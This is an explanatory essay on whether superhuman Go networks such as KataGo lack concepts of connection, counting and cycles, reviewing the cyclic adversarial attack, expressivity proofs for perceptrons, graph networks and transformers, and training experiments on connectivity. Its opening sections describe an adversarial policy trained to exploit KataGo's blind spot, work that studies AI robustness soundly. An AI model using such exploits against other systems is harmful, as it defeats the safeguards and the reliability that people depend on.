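# Can Superhuman Neural Networks Lack the Concepts of Connection, Count and Cycle?

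## The question, and the terms it needs

Some neural networks play the board game Go better than any human but still misjudge positions that depend on one simple fact about the whole board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game played by KataGo, an open-source program well above the level of the best professionals. KataGo had built a large ring of stones, which its opponent was gradually surrounding. Until the opponent's 189th move, KataGo could have saved the ring and the game with moves that a person with a few months' experience might have found, but it played none of them and lost both.

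The opponent was another program, which the researchers had trained to beat KataGo and which loses to amateurs. Its method is called the cyclic attack. One natural explanation of its success is that KataGo's network lacks a concept. On this view, the network has learned a great deal about Go, but nothing in it corresponds to stones forming a ring, or perhaps even to stones being connected. That may be right, but "lacks a concept" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The answer also matters outside Go, because if skill can grow this far without a grasp of something as simple as a ring, then skill alone is weak evidence that a system has grasped what people want from it, which is much harder to define.

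### The rules of Go that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, directly or through other stones of that colour, form a group; diagonal contact does not count. (The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls this a "string" and uses "group" for looser clusters.) An empty point next to any stone of a group is a liberty of that group. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

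An eye is an empty space inside a group. The opponent normally cannot play there, because the new stone would have no liberties, unless the move fills the group's last liberty and so captures it. A group with one eye can therefore be captured once the opponent has filled all its outside liberties. Two eyes make a group permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both with one move. A group without two eyes may have to win a race, in which two opposing groups can each survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest case, if each group has four liberties, the player who moves first wins. If one has four and the other has five, the group with five wins whoever moves first.

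A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. The ring gives no protection by itself, because an opponent with stones inside and outside the ring can fill its liberties from both sides.

Much of this depends on connection, as the formal rules show. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor say that a stone "reaches" empty if a path of adjacent points of its own colour leads from it to an empty point, and a capture removes every opposing stone that does not reach empty. The path can have any length, so a stone in one corner may escape capture only because of an empty point in the opposite corner. KataGo's published rules define connection recursively: two points are connected if they are adjacent, or if one of them is connected to a neighbour of the other. A program can find connected stones by marking one stone, then its neighbours of the same colour, then their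 neighbours, until a round adds nothing. A few lines of ordinary code do this without error, and KataGo contains such code to apply the rules. Any missing concept is therefore missing from the neural network, not from the program as a whole.

### Global structural concepts

Call a property of a whole arrangement a global structural concept if no small part of the arrangement reveals it. Three kinds matter most.

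Connectivity is whether an unbroken path joins two points. If a line of black stones winds from one corner of the board to another, removing one stone near the middle puts the two ends in different groups, although nothing near either end has changed.

Counting can also depend on points spread across the board. The outcome of the race above depended on whether a group had four liberties or five. Those liberties can lie so far apart that a small window on the board shows only one or two of them at a time.

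A cycle is a path that returns to its start. Any short stretch of a large ring of stones is a line of stones that could equally belong to an open chain. The eight stones around a single point, however, fit into a three-by-three window, so a local test can recognize that ring. Whether an arrangement counts as global therefore depends on its size relative to the window, and a network could well handle small rings correctly but fail on large ones.

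### What the networks compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The input, here a board position coded as grids of numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. No programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows. The main designs differ in which numbers a layer can combine.

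A convolutional layer computes new values for each point from the old values in a small window around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero, describes Go as well suited to this design, partly because liberties depend on adjacency between points. Whether a point is a liberty depends only on that point and its neighbors, but which group the liberty belongs to, and how many others that group has, can depend on stones anywhere on the board.

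The KataGo network that Wu (2019) described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* starts with a five-by-five convolutional layer, followed by blocks of two three-by-three layers. The first layer carries information two points in every direction and each block carries it two points further, so eight blocks are enough to link opposite corners of the board. The largest network in Wu's main training run had 20 blocks, so distance alone is not an obstacle. Tracing a winding path can require many more layers. A group can easily contain a path of a hundred stones, and tracing it at one stone per layer would take more than twice the 41 convolutional layers in the body of that network. Whether a network can trace more than one stone per layer depends on its weights.

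Wu also added global pooling to KataGo, which gives the network some information about the whole board. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that the original AlphaZero network had no component that could take in the entire board at once. At a few places in KataGo's network, global pooling computes averages and maxima over all points and feeds them back to every point. In a test of about two days, a version with most of this pooling removed needed roughly 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. Pooling should help with counting, since an average over a board of known size gives the total. It does not record which points are adjacent, so pooling alone cannot determine whether two stones are connected.

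Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use attention layers, which have no window. For each position i (a word, say, or an image patch), the layer computes three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The new content at i is a weighted average of the values at all positions, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weight aᵢⱼ grows with the match between qᵢ and kⱼ. Any position can draw on any other in a single layer. But the layer matches positions in pairs, and connection depends on chains in which A touches B, B touches C, and so on. Long chains require several layers or a cleverer shortcut.

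Graph networks work on nodes and the edges between them. Every node holds a vector. In each round of message passing, a node adds up the messages from its neighbours and updates its own vector, so after t rounds the vector depends only on nodes at most t edges away.

### Self-play and search

KataGo follows AlphaZero's method, which combines a network with a search. For a position s, the network f gives two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy p assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value v estimates the result of the game.

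The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It walks down from the current position, and at each step it takes the move c with the highest score

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far beyond c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, n(c) is the number of times the search has gone through c, N is the sum of n over all the moves available at that point, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good evaluations so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position outside the known tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the result is included in the averages for the moves that led there. The number of positions examined in this way before each move is called the number of visits,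 and the program usually plays the move that the search has gone through most often. Search makes the program much stronger. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's strongest network of the time at the level of a weak professional without search, and above every human when it used more than 128 visits.

The program trains by playing against itself. Let z be the final result of a game and π the distribution of the search's visits over the moves in a position. Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over moves a, plus a penalty on large weights. KataGo uses a slightly different error for the result. Training moves the value towards actual results and the policy towards the search's choices. Because the network plays better with search than alone, it learns from a stronger player than itself, and each improvement strengthens the next round of search. KataGo's main run in 2019 began with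 random play and went through about 4.2 million games in 19 days.

This procedure doesn't explicitly train the network to identify whether stones are connected or form a ring. Wu added other training targets, including the final owner of every point on the board, which gives the network direct feedback on which stones survived. The input also marks stones that have one, two or three liberties, so ordinary code does the smallest counts. The network would have to learn larger counts, and rings, because they help it predict moves, owners and results. How much they help depends on how often they matter in the games, which the program generates itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) says that AlphaZero keeps its self-play games in a queue and drops older games as new ones arrive. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that training against one's current self can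 lead to overfitting. A shape that neither side tends to build will stay rare in the data, however many games the program plays.

Search corrects some of the resulting errors. But it relies on the network's value at the edge of the tree, so if the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the search result has the same error until the tree reaches far enough ahead to include the capture.

### Three meanings of "lacks the concept"

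The strongest claim is that a network could not compute the property with any weights. This is a claim about expressivity, which is what a network of a given design can compute with the best possible weights, and it requires a proof. Typically the proof takes two inputs, one with the property and one without, and shows that the network must give the same output for both whatever its weights. Failed training runs cannot establish the claim, but a single hand-built set of weights that works would refute it. Because the Go board is finite, a large enough network could in principle store the right answer for every one of its roughly 10¹⁷² positions. Useful results about expressivity therefore concern networks of limited size, or networks whose inputs grow while the number of layers stays fixed.

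A failure of learnability occurs when suitable weights exist but training does not find them. The network has probably settled on a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer on most training cases without computing the property. Supporting this claim takes both a reason to think the design is sufficient and errors on inputs that the heuristic would get wrong, such as pairs of boards in which a single stone opens or closes a ring. If the same design succeeds after retraining on different data, the original data were at fault. However, success on one set of tests doesn't prove that the network computes the property, because a better heuristic would also pass.

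The network may also contain the information without using it. Researchers look for the information with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a property off the network's internal values, called activations. The probe has to be simple because the raw board already determines whether there is a ring, and a powerful enough probe could work that out by itself. Even a good probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the chosen move or the predicted result changes. Wang and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. A few channels deep in the network diverged clearly. The network therefore responds to the difference, but the divergence could reflect either a concept of a ring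 or just a reaction to some local change that comes with breaking one.

KataGo's lost ring is consistent with all three claims, but each has a different remedy. If the problem is expressivity, the network must be larger or designed differently. If the problem is learning, better data may fix it. If the network holds the information but doesn't use it, changing how later layers use it might be enough.

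### Average and worst case

A system's average performance is its expected score over some distribution of situations, usually those it ordinarily meets. Its worst-case performance is its lowest score in any situation, including one that an opponent has prepared. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) describe the Go results as a case of worst-case performance lagging behind average performance. The corresponding measure in game theory is exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gets against a fixed player than it would get if both sides played perfectly.

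"Superhuman" normally describes average performance. Silver and colleagues based the word on 100-game matches against other strong programs. For KataGo, Wang and colleagues used Elo ratings, which turn results into a single scale of strength. They estimated that at 512 visits the program was more than 600 points above the top human, a gap at which the stronger side's expected score is about 97%. Results against people also suggest that KataGo is stronger. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

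An Elo estimate of this sort assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. The cyclic attack breaks this assumption, since amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects the label "superhuman" because strong amateurs can learn the attack and win with it. That objection is fair if "superhuman" means that no human can win. But it doesn't change the average results, and a network can achieve those while lacking a concept entirely if positions that require the concept are rare.

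## What has been proved about connectivity and cycles

The claim that a network cannot compute connectivity, whatever its weights, is older than any strong Go program and has now been proved for several kinds of network. Each proof depends on a restriction, such as a single layer of weights, interchangeable nodes or a fixed number of layers. Most of these restrictions do not apply to KataGo's network.

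### Perceptrons

The oldest proof is in *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The input is a grid of points, each black or white, and X is the set of black points. The network has a stock of partial predicates φ, each of which equals 1 or 0 depending on the colours of a few points. It answers yes if

Σ α(φ) φ(X) > θ,

where the weights α(φ) and the threshold θ can have any values. The order of a property is the smallest k for which some network of this kind gives the right answer on every figure while each of its partial predicates depends on at most k points. The number of partial predicates is unlimited. "More than ten points are black" has order 1, and "two neighbouring points are both black" has order 2.

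Connectedness has no bounded order. To see why, take a grid with 2m + 1 rows and 4m² columns. Make every point in the odd-numbered rows black, along with some of the points in the m even-numbered rows. The figure is connected exactly when each even-numbered row has at least one black point. Let xᵢ be the number of black points in the i-th even-numbered row.

Suppose a network of order k recognizes connectedness. Moving points within a row doesn't change the right answer, so we can average the network's sum over all such rearrangements and the answers stay correct. The averaged sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the counts x₁, …, xₘ, because any function of k points is a weighted sum of terms that equal 1 when certain points are all black, and the average of such a term is a polynomial in the counts. This polynomial exceeds θ exactly when every xᵢ is positive.

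Now set xᵢ = (t − 2i + 1)² and let t run through 0, 1, …, 2m. All the counts are positive when t is even, and exactly one is zero when t is odd. The polynomial therefore crosses θ at least 2m times, so its degree in t is at least 2m. Each xᵢ has degree 2 in t, so the polynomial's degree in t is also at most 2k. So k ≥ m, and m grows without limit as the grid grows.

The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but it needs a large grid. On a 19-by-19 board, the construction fits only for m = 2, because m = 3 would take 36 columns. With m = 2, the proof shows only that the order is at least 2, which rules out almost nothing.

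Minsky and Papert also found a global quantity that is not subject to this limit. The Euler number is the number of black points, minus the number of neighbouring black pairs, plus the number of two-by-two black squares. It equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Eight stones in a ring around a point give 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, which is one piece minus one hole. Without one of the stones, the total is 7 − 6 = 1. Every term depends on at most four points, so the order stays at 4 however large the grid is. If a figure is known to be in one piece, local counts are therefore enough to determine whether it contains a ring. They are not enough if it may have several pieces, because a ring plus a separate stone has the same total as a single open chain, 1. Minsky and Papert showed that, among properties unchanged by stretching and bending, only those that depend on the Euler number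 alone have bounded order.

The theorem covers networks with one layer of adjustable weights. In networks with more, later layers can combine the results of earlier ones, and the argument about degrees no longer applies.

### Message passing and the colour test

Graph networks have many layers, but their basic form has a different weakness. Each node receives the sum of its neighbours' messages, without any record of which neighbour sent which message. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman described a procedure in 1968 that works the same way. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour that encodes its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours, repeats included. The procedure stops when a round produces no new distinctions between nodes. Two graphs that end up with different collections of colours have different structures, but graphs with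 matching collections may also differ in structure.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that if this colour test cannot distinguish two graphs, no message-passing network can. A network can distinguish every pair of graphs that the test can if its update never turns two different collections into the same vector.

Consider a cycle of six nodes and, as a second graph, two separate triangles. Let the update be

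new vector of v = U(old vector of v, Σ M(old vector of u)),

with the sum taken over the neighbours u of v. U and M can be any functions at all. Every node starts with the same vector a. In both graphs every node has exactly two neighbours, so after one round every node has the vector b = U(a, 2M(a)). After the second round every node has c = U(b, 2M(b)), and so on for any number of rounds. The network computes its final answer from six copies of one vector in either case, so it gives the same answer for both graphs. Yet one graph is connected and the other isn't. The same argument works for a cycle of 200 nodes and two cycles of 100.

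Both graphs contain cycles, and message passing can detect whether a graph has any cycle at all. Each round marks every node that has at most one unmarked neighbour. This eventually marks every node of a tree, but it never marks a node on a cycle, because each of those always has two unmarked neighbours on the cycle. However, message passing can't in general determine which nodes and edges belong to a cycle. Suppose we add an edge joining the two triangles, and another joining two opposite nodes of the six-node cycle. In both graphs the new edge connects two nodes with three neighbours each, and each of the other four nodes has one neighbour of that kind and one with two neighbours, so the colour test cannot tell the graphs apart. But the new edge lies on no cycle in the first graph, which would split into two pieces without it, and on two cycles in the second.

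A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects a graph. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity*, proved that most of the more powerful designs then available could not identify bridges either, or nodes whose removal disconnects the graph. Giving the network the shortest-path distance between every pair of nodes was enough for it to identify bridges. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, showed that message passing cannot count how often a connected pattern of three or more nodes occurs with no extra edges among those nodes.

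These limits hold without any unproved assumption, but they all depend on the nodes being interchangeable. Suppose instead that each node starts with a different number and, in every round, takes the smallest number held by itself or a neighbour. On the six-node cycle, numbered 1 to 6, every node has 1 after three rounds. On the two triangles, numbered 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, the nodes of the first end with 1 and those of the second with 4. After enough rounds, two nodes have the same number exactly when a path joins them.

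A network that plays Go is in this better position because a convolutional layer applies different weights to the point above and the point to the left, and the edge of the board lets the network distinguish locations. The colour test therefore does not limit KataGo, but the number of rounds might, because in this method a number moves only one edge per round.

### Transformers and circuits

An attention layer can combine information from any two positions, so distance is not a problem for transformers. Depth still is. The proofs compare transformers with circuits of logical gates, where depth is the longest route from an input to the output. Four classes of problems matter here, with n as the length of the input:

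- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth, whatever n is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. A gate can have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows gates that output whatever the majority of their inputs are, which makes counting possible.
- L contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve with working memory proportional to log n. That is enough for a few counters and pointers into the input, but not for a list of the points already visited.
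- NL has the same memory limit, but the program may guess at each step, and the answer is yes if any sequence of guesses leads to yes.

Each class contains the one before it, under the usual condition that a simple program can write out the circuit for each n. AC0 is known to be strictly smaller than TC0, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses this result. Nobody has proved that TC0 is strictly smaller than L, or even than NL.

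A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 if its numbers have a length proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. An attention layer multiplies numbers, sums as many as n of the products and divides, and circuits with majority gates can do each of these operations at a fixed depth. A fixed stack of layers is therefore also a circuit of fixed depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the numbers have a fixed length, however long the input, the transformer stays within AC0, a smaller class, because rounding after each addition prevents exact counting.

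Connectivity is probably outside TC0. If edges have directions, a program can decide whether there is a path by storing only the current node and guessing the next, which puts the problem in NL. The problem is also complete for NL, meaning that every other problem in NL translates into it. For graphs without directions, like the stones on a Go board, Omer Reingold found a method that needs no guessing, which puts the problem in L. This version is also complete for L, so a TC0 circuit that solved it would solve everything in L. Most complexity theorists expect that to be impossible, but no one has proved it.

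AC0 circuits cannot determine connectivity, and proving this requires no unproven assumptions. The proof turns a string of bits into a graph with two parallel tracks. At each 0 both tracks continue straight on, and at each 1 they swap places, so the start of the upper track connects to the end of the lower one exactly when the number of 1s is odd. An AC0 circuit that could determine connectivity could therefore determine whether that number is odd, which AC0 circuits provably cannot do.

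The tracks cross, but chains of stones on a board cannot. In *Planar and Grid Graph Reachability Problems*, Allender, Barrington and colleagues (2009) proved that deciding whether a path exists between two points on a square grid is at least as hard as every problem in NC1. This class lies between TC0 and L, and its circuits use two-input gates and have depth proportional to log n. Intuitively, paths can represent logical formulas. Two gaps in series act as an AND, since a path has to get through both, and two gaps side by side act as an OR. The grid problem may be easier than the hardest problems in L, so for a growing Go board, the limit on fixed-depth transformers depends on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

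### How a little more depth suffices

The limit disappears if the number of layers grows with log n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved this with a standard method called repeated squaring. It uses the fact that any path has a midpoint. Let R₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same node or neighbours. Then define

Rₛ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both Rₛ(i, k) and Rₛ(k, j) are true.

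R₁ covers paths of up to two steps, R₂ up to four, and Rₛ up to 2ˢ. The two ends of a chain of 100 stones are 99 steps apart, so seven rounds are enough, while following the chain one stone at a time takes 99 rounds.

In the transformer, each round takes two layers. Each pair (i, j) has its own input position, and each triple (i, k, j) has a blank padding position. In the first layer, each triple's position looks up the values for (i, k) and (k, j) and stores whether both are true. In the second, each pair's position averages the stored values over all its triples and checks whether the result is above zero. Including the layers for setup and for reading out the answer, the transformer uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n nodes, which is 32 layers for 128 nodes and 36 for the 361 points of a Go board.

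This construction needs few layers, but it also needs n³ blank padding positions, or about 47 million for a Go board. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 80 layers would be deep enough for graphs of 2.1 billion nodes, but the padding would then take about 10²⁸ positions. The proof also assumes that attention puts all its weight on the best-matching positions, which real attention only approximates. Reach can grow faster in other constructions, and in one simplified transformer it triples with every layer.

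Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds weights that use depth in this way. They used a task closely related to connectivity, in which the network follows five objects through a sequence of rearrangements, much like following five tracks that keep swapping places. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and measured how long a sequence the best model of each size could handle with at least 95% accuracy. This length grew exponentially with depth. According to their fitted curves, going from 6 layers to 24 increases it from about 23 rearrangements to about 310. Making a six-layer network eight times as wide, from 128 to 1,024, increases it only from about 9 to about 30. For this task at least, the trained networks used extra depth much as the theory predicts.

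### Padding, loops and written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with enough padding can solve exactly the problems in TC0, so padding alone does not take a transformer out of that class. The blank positions let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. London and Kanade showed that fixed-precision transformers reach all of AC0 with padding and fall short of it without padding. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that with padding, most other design choices stop mattering, and only precision and depth change what a transformer can compute.

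Looping means running the same block of layers several times. It adds depth without adding weights, so a model can loop more times on a longer input. With padding and about log n loops for an input of length n, a transformer can solve every problem in NL, including connectivity in directed graphs.

A model that writes out its reasoning can compute more, because each written step becomes input for the next. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Such a model could trace a chain of stones by writing down each stone as it reached it. With only about log n written steps, however, the transformer stays within TC0, although the same number of loops is enough for connectivity. Written steps also take time, since the model has to produce them one after another.

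| Transformer | What it can compute | Connectivity in a general graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, fixed precision | at most AC0 | impossible, proved |
| Fixed depth, precision growing with log n, with padding | exactly TC0 | impossible if TC0 is smaller than L |
| Fixed depth, about log n written steps | at most TC0 | impossible if TC0 is smaller than L |
| Depth growing with log n, with padding | all of NL and more | possible, proved |
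| Fixed depth, written steps growing as a power of n | everything that takes a power of n in time | possible, proved |

The conditional limit could turn out to be false. Because fixed-depth transformers with padding match TC0 exactly, a proof that TC0 equals L would mean that such a transformer can solve connectivity on undirected graphs of any size.

Such a surprise has become less far-fetched since October 2026, when AI systems began to settle old problems in complexity theory. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many hardness results, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI also proved that random choices don't let a program with logarithmic memory solve any more problems, and it released a machine-checked proof, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity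 and Lean* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply.

None of these results separates TC0 from NC1, L or NL, so the limit on connectivity was still conditional in early December. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the new proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, partly because OpenAI had just proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication that Aaronson had thought almost as hard to prove. Fortnow responds to such hopes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) by saying that no good approach exists. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from L.

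### A board of fixed size

Resolving that question would change little for Go. The classes describe what happens as inputs grow, whereas some finite network can compute any given property of a 361-point board. How large and deep that network has to be, and whether training finds its weights, remain open questions.

Information can travel 82 points across the board in a KataGo-style network with 40 blocks, one point for each three-by-three layer and two for the opening layer. A black chain can fill the top row, step down at the right edge, fill the third row, step down at the left edge, and continue this way to the bottom of the board. This chain has 199 stones, and its two ends are 198 steps apart along the chain but only 18 points apart on the board. A network that starts at one end and marks one more stone in each layer gets less than halfway along the chain.

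That rules out only one method. Information about the whole board reaches every point within the first eight blocks, and a wide enough network could use it more efficiently. For example, it could compute which border points of each two-by-two square connect inside the square, combine four such squares into a four-by-four square, and so on. Starting from single points, five doublings cover the board. Information would have to travel only about the width of the board in total, although each merger would need some layers of its own. Repeated squaring suits this kind of network less well, because it needs a value for each of about 130,000 pairs of points, and a convolutional layer cannot look up a value at a distant point chosen by the input.

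Global pooling removes the limit on distance and makes it easy to compute the Euler number, which for black stones is the number of groups minus the number of holes in them. Local layers can detect stones, neighbouring pairs and two-by-two squares of one colour, and an average over the board gives the totals needed for the calculation. The Euler number does not show which group has the hole, and an extra group elsewhere would offset the hole in a ring. Pooling can also signal to the whole board that a trace from one stone has reached an empty point, but the other layers still have to follow the chain.

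The theorems don't show whether training finds any of these methods. Merrill and Sabharwal's trained models learned to use their depth, but every training sequence required exact tracking. Chains that wind across the whole board are rare in self-play, so a network could follow a chain for a few dozen stones, guess the rest and lose very few games as a result.

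## Training experiments on connectivity

Researchers can test whether training finds a suitable method by choosing a task that the network is able to solve and generating as many training examples as they like. They then test the trained network on new examples of the same kind and on examples with a different shape, where a heuristic is likely to fail.

### Two chains and two cliques

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of sharing an edge. The input was the full table of edges. For every pair of nodes, the network had to output whether a path joined them, and a graph counted as solved only if all the answers were right. Training used a billion graphs, each shown once.

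The trained networks solved almost all new graphs from the same random source as their training graphs. Memorization cannot explain this, because 20 nodes allow about 10⁵⁷ different graphs. Ye and colleagues then tested the networks on two very simple kinds of graph. One consisted of two separate ten-node chains, and the other of two separate ten-node cliques, which are sets of nodes that all share edges with each other. The networks solved almost none of either kind. Adding layers and searching widely over the training settings did not help.

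### How far each layer can reach

To find out whether two layers are enough for these graphs, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output next to the earlier outputs instead of adding them together. Let A be the matrix with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if i and j are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise. The entry (Aᵐ)ᵢⱼ counts the walks of m steps from i to j, including walks that pause at a node, so it is positive exactly when i and j are at most m steps apart.

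The network starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, which labels the nodes. Each layer then computes

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

and appends the result to h. Here n is the number of nodes, W holds the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Now set W to the identity matrix. If h contains Aᵐ, then h hᵀ contains Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A²ᵐ, and multiplying by h once more gives A³ᵐ. The reach therefore triples with every layer, from 1 step to 3, then 9, then 27.

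The diameter of a graph is the largest number of steps needed to get between any two connected nodes. With these weights, L layers solve every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

Ye and colleagues also proved that no other non-negative weights do better. If no layer ever gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes, information spreads at most 3ᴸ steps, so the network misses a connected pair that is 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart. If some layer does give an unconnected pair a positive score, only a limited number of nodes can be responsible for that error. One can then build a graph that keeps those nodes as they are and puts a chain of 3ᴸ + 1 steps elsewhere. Because the weights are non-negative, nothing in the new graph can cancel the error. In both cases, the network fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, as long as there are enough nodes. For two layers,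 23 nodes are enough.

Trained networks came close to this limit even when their weights could be negative. Simplified two-layer networks trained on 24-node graphs were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that. For three-layer networks on 64-node graphs, the cutoff was 27 steps. A standard two-layer transformer had the same 9-step limit as the simplified version.

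The model failed on two chains even though two layers are expressive enough to handle them. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, which is just within reach of two layers, and any two nodes of a clique are one step apart. Suitable weights exist for both arrangements, but training produced different ones.

### The degree-counting shortcut

Renumbering the nodes of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected. If each layer of the simplified network respects this symmetry, every n-by-n block of W equals aI + bJ, where J is the matrix whose entries are all 1, and a and b are numbers specific to that block. The trained weights came close to this form, even though nobody imposed it during training.

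The I terms multiply A by itself, which follows paths, so Ye and colleagues call them the algorithmic channel. The J terms, the heuristic channel, produce products such as A J A, whose entry for i and j is dᵢdⱼ, where dᵢ is one more than the number of neighbours of i. This channel gives every pair of nodes a positive score, and a higher one if both have many neighbours, whether or not a path connects them.

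Counting neighbours is a good way to predict whether two nodes are connected in random graphs, where nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large piece. It is useless on two separate cliques of ten nodes, because every node has nine neighbours, so two nodes in different cliques get the same score as two in the same clique. It also barely helps to tell two chains apart, because all nodes except the four ends have two neighbours.

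Graphs beyond the network's capacity strengthen this shortcut because of how the training error depends on the network's scores. In the analysis, a score z becomes a probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. For an unconnected pair, the error rises with z at the constant rate α, so training pushes the score down with the same force whatever its value. For a connected pair, training pulls the score up with force α(1 − φ)/φ. This force is about 0.01α when the network gives the pair a probability of 99%, and 99α when the probability is 1%.

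If two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, the algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero, whatever its weights. The upward pull then stays very strong until the heuristic channel raises the score. A few such pairs can outweigh many unconnected pairs that push the other way. If all connected pairs are within 3ᴸ steps, however, the algorithmic channel soon gives them high scores and their pull almost disappears. The push from unconnected pairs remains and drives the heuristic channel towards zero.

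A one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs went through both stages. Both channels grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, because either one could raise the scores of easy pairs. After that, the algorithmic channel kept growing and the heuristic channel shrank.

### Repair by leaving out graphs

This analysis suggests training only on graphs whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. In the one-layer network, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights (measured by their squared size) to nearly 100%. Ye and colleagues then retrained the standard two-layer transformer on 20-node random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. It now generalized to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. Since the design was the same, this confirms that the original data caused the problem.

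Even when Ye and colleagues mixed some graphs beyond capacity into the training data, the simplified network solved every pair of chains as long as the algorithmic channel's share stayed above roughly 90%.

But the limit on diameter can also be too strict. A one-layer network has a capacity of 3. When trained on graphs of diameter 2 or less, it handled short test chains but failed on longer ones still within its capacity. With a limit of 4 it did poorly on both, and a limit of 3 worked best. Training apparently needs examples that use the network's full capacity.

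That may also be why extra layers didn't help in the original experiment. No path in a 20-node graph needs more than 19 steps, so every training graph was within the capacity of a three-layer network and none required the extra layers. The pull from unreachable pairs cannot explain why the deeper networks failed.

### Learning to search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) also found that transformers can learn a real algorithm for connectivity if the training data leave no useful shortcut. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, they used directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next node on a path between them. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, which is roughly how many steps ahead one has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

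Ordinary random graphs nearly always have a lookahead of 1 or 2. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million examples from such graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which appeared only rarely in its training data. The researchers then built a training set in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple heuristics didn't work. A model of the same design trained on this set was almost perfect on every kind of test graph. When trained only on lookaheads up to 12, the model could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

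To find out what the successful network had learned, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, noted which changes affected the answer, and traced what information each important weight carried. At each node's position, the network stored a set of nodes that could be reached from that node or could reach it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance they covered could double from layer to layer. This method accounted for almost all the answers they examined, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained network. The network did not always merge the largest sets available, which probably explains why it failed on lookaheads longer than those it had trained on.

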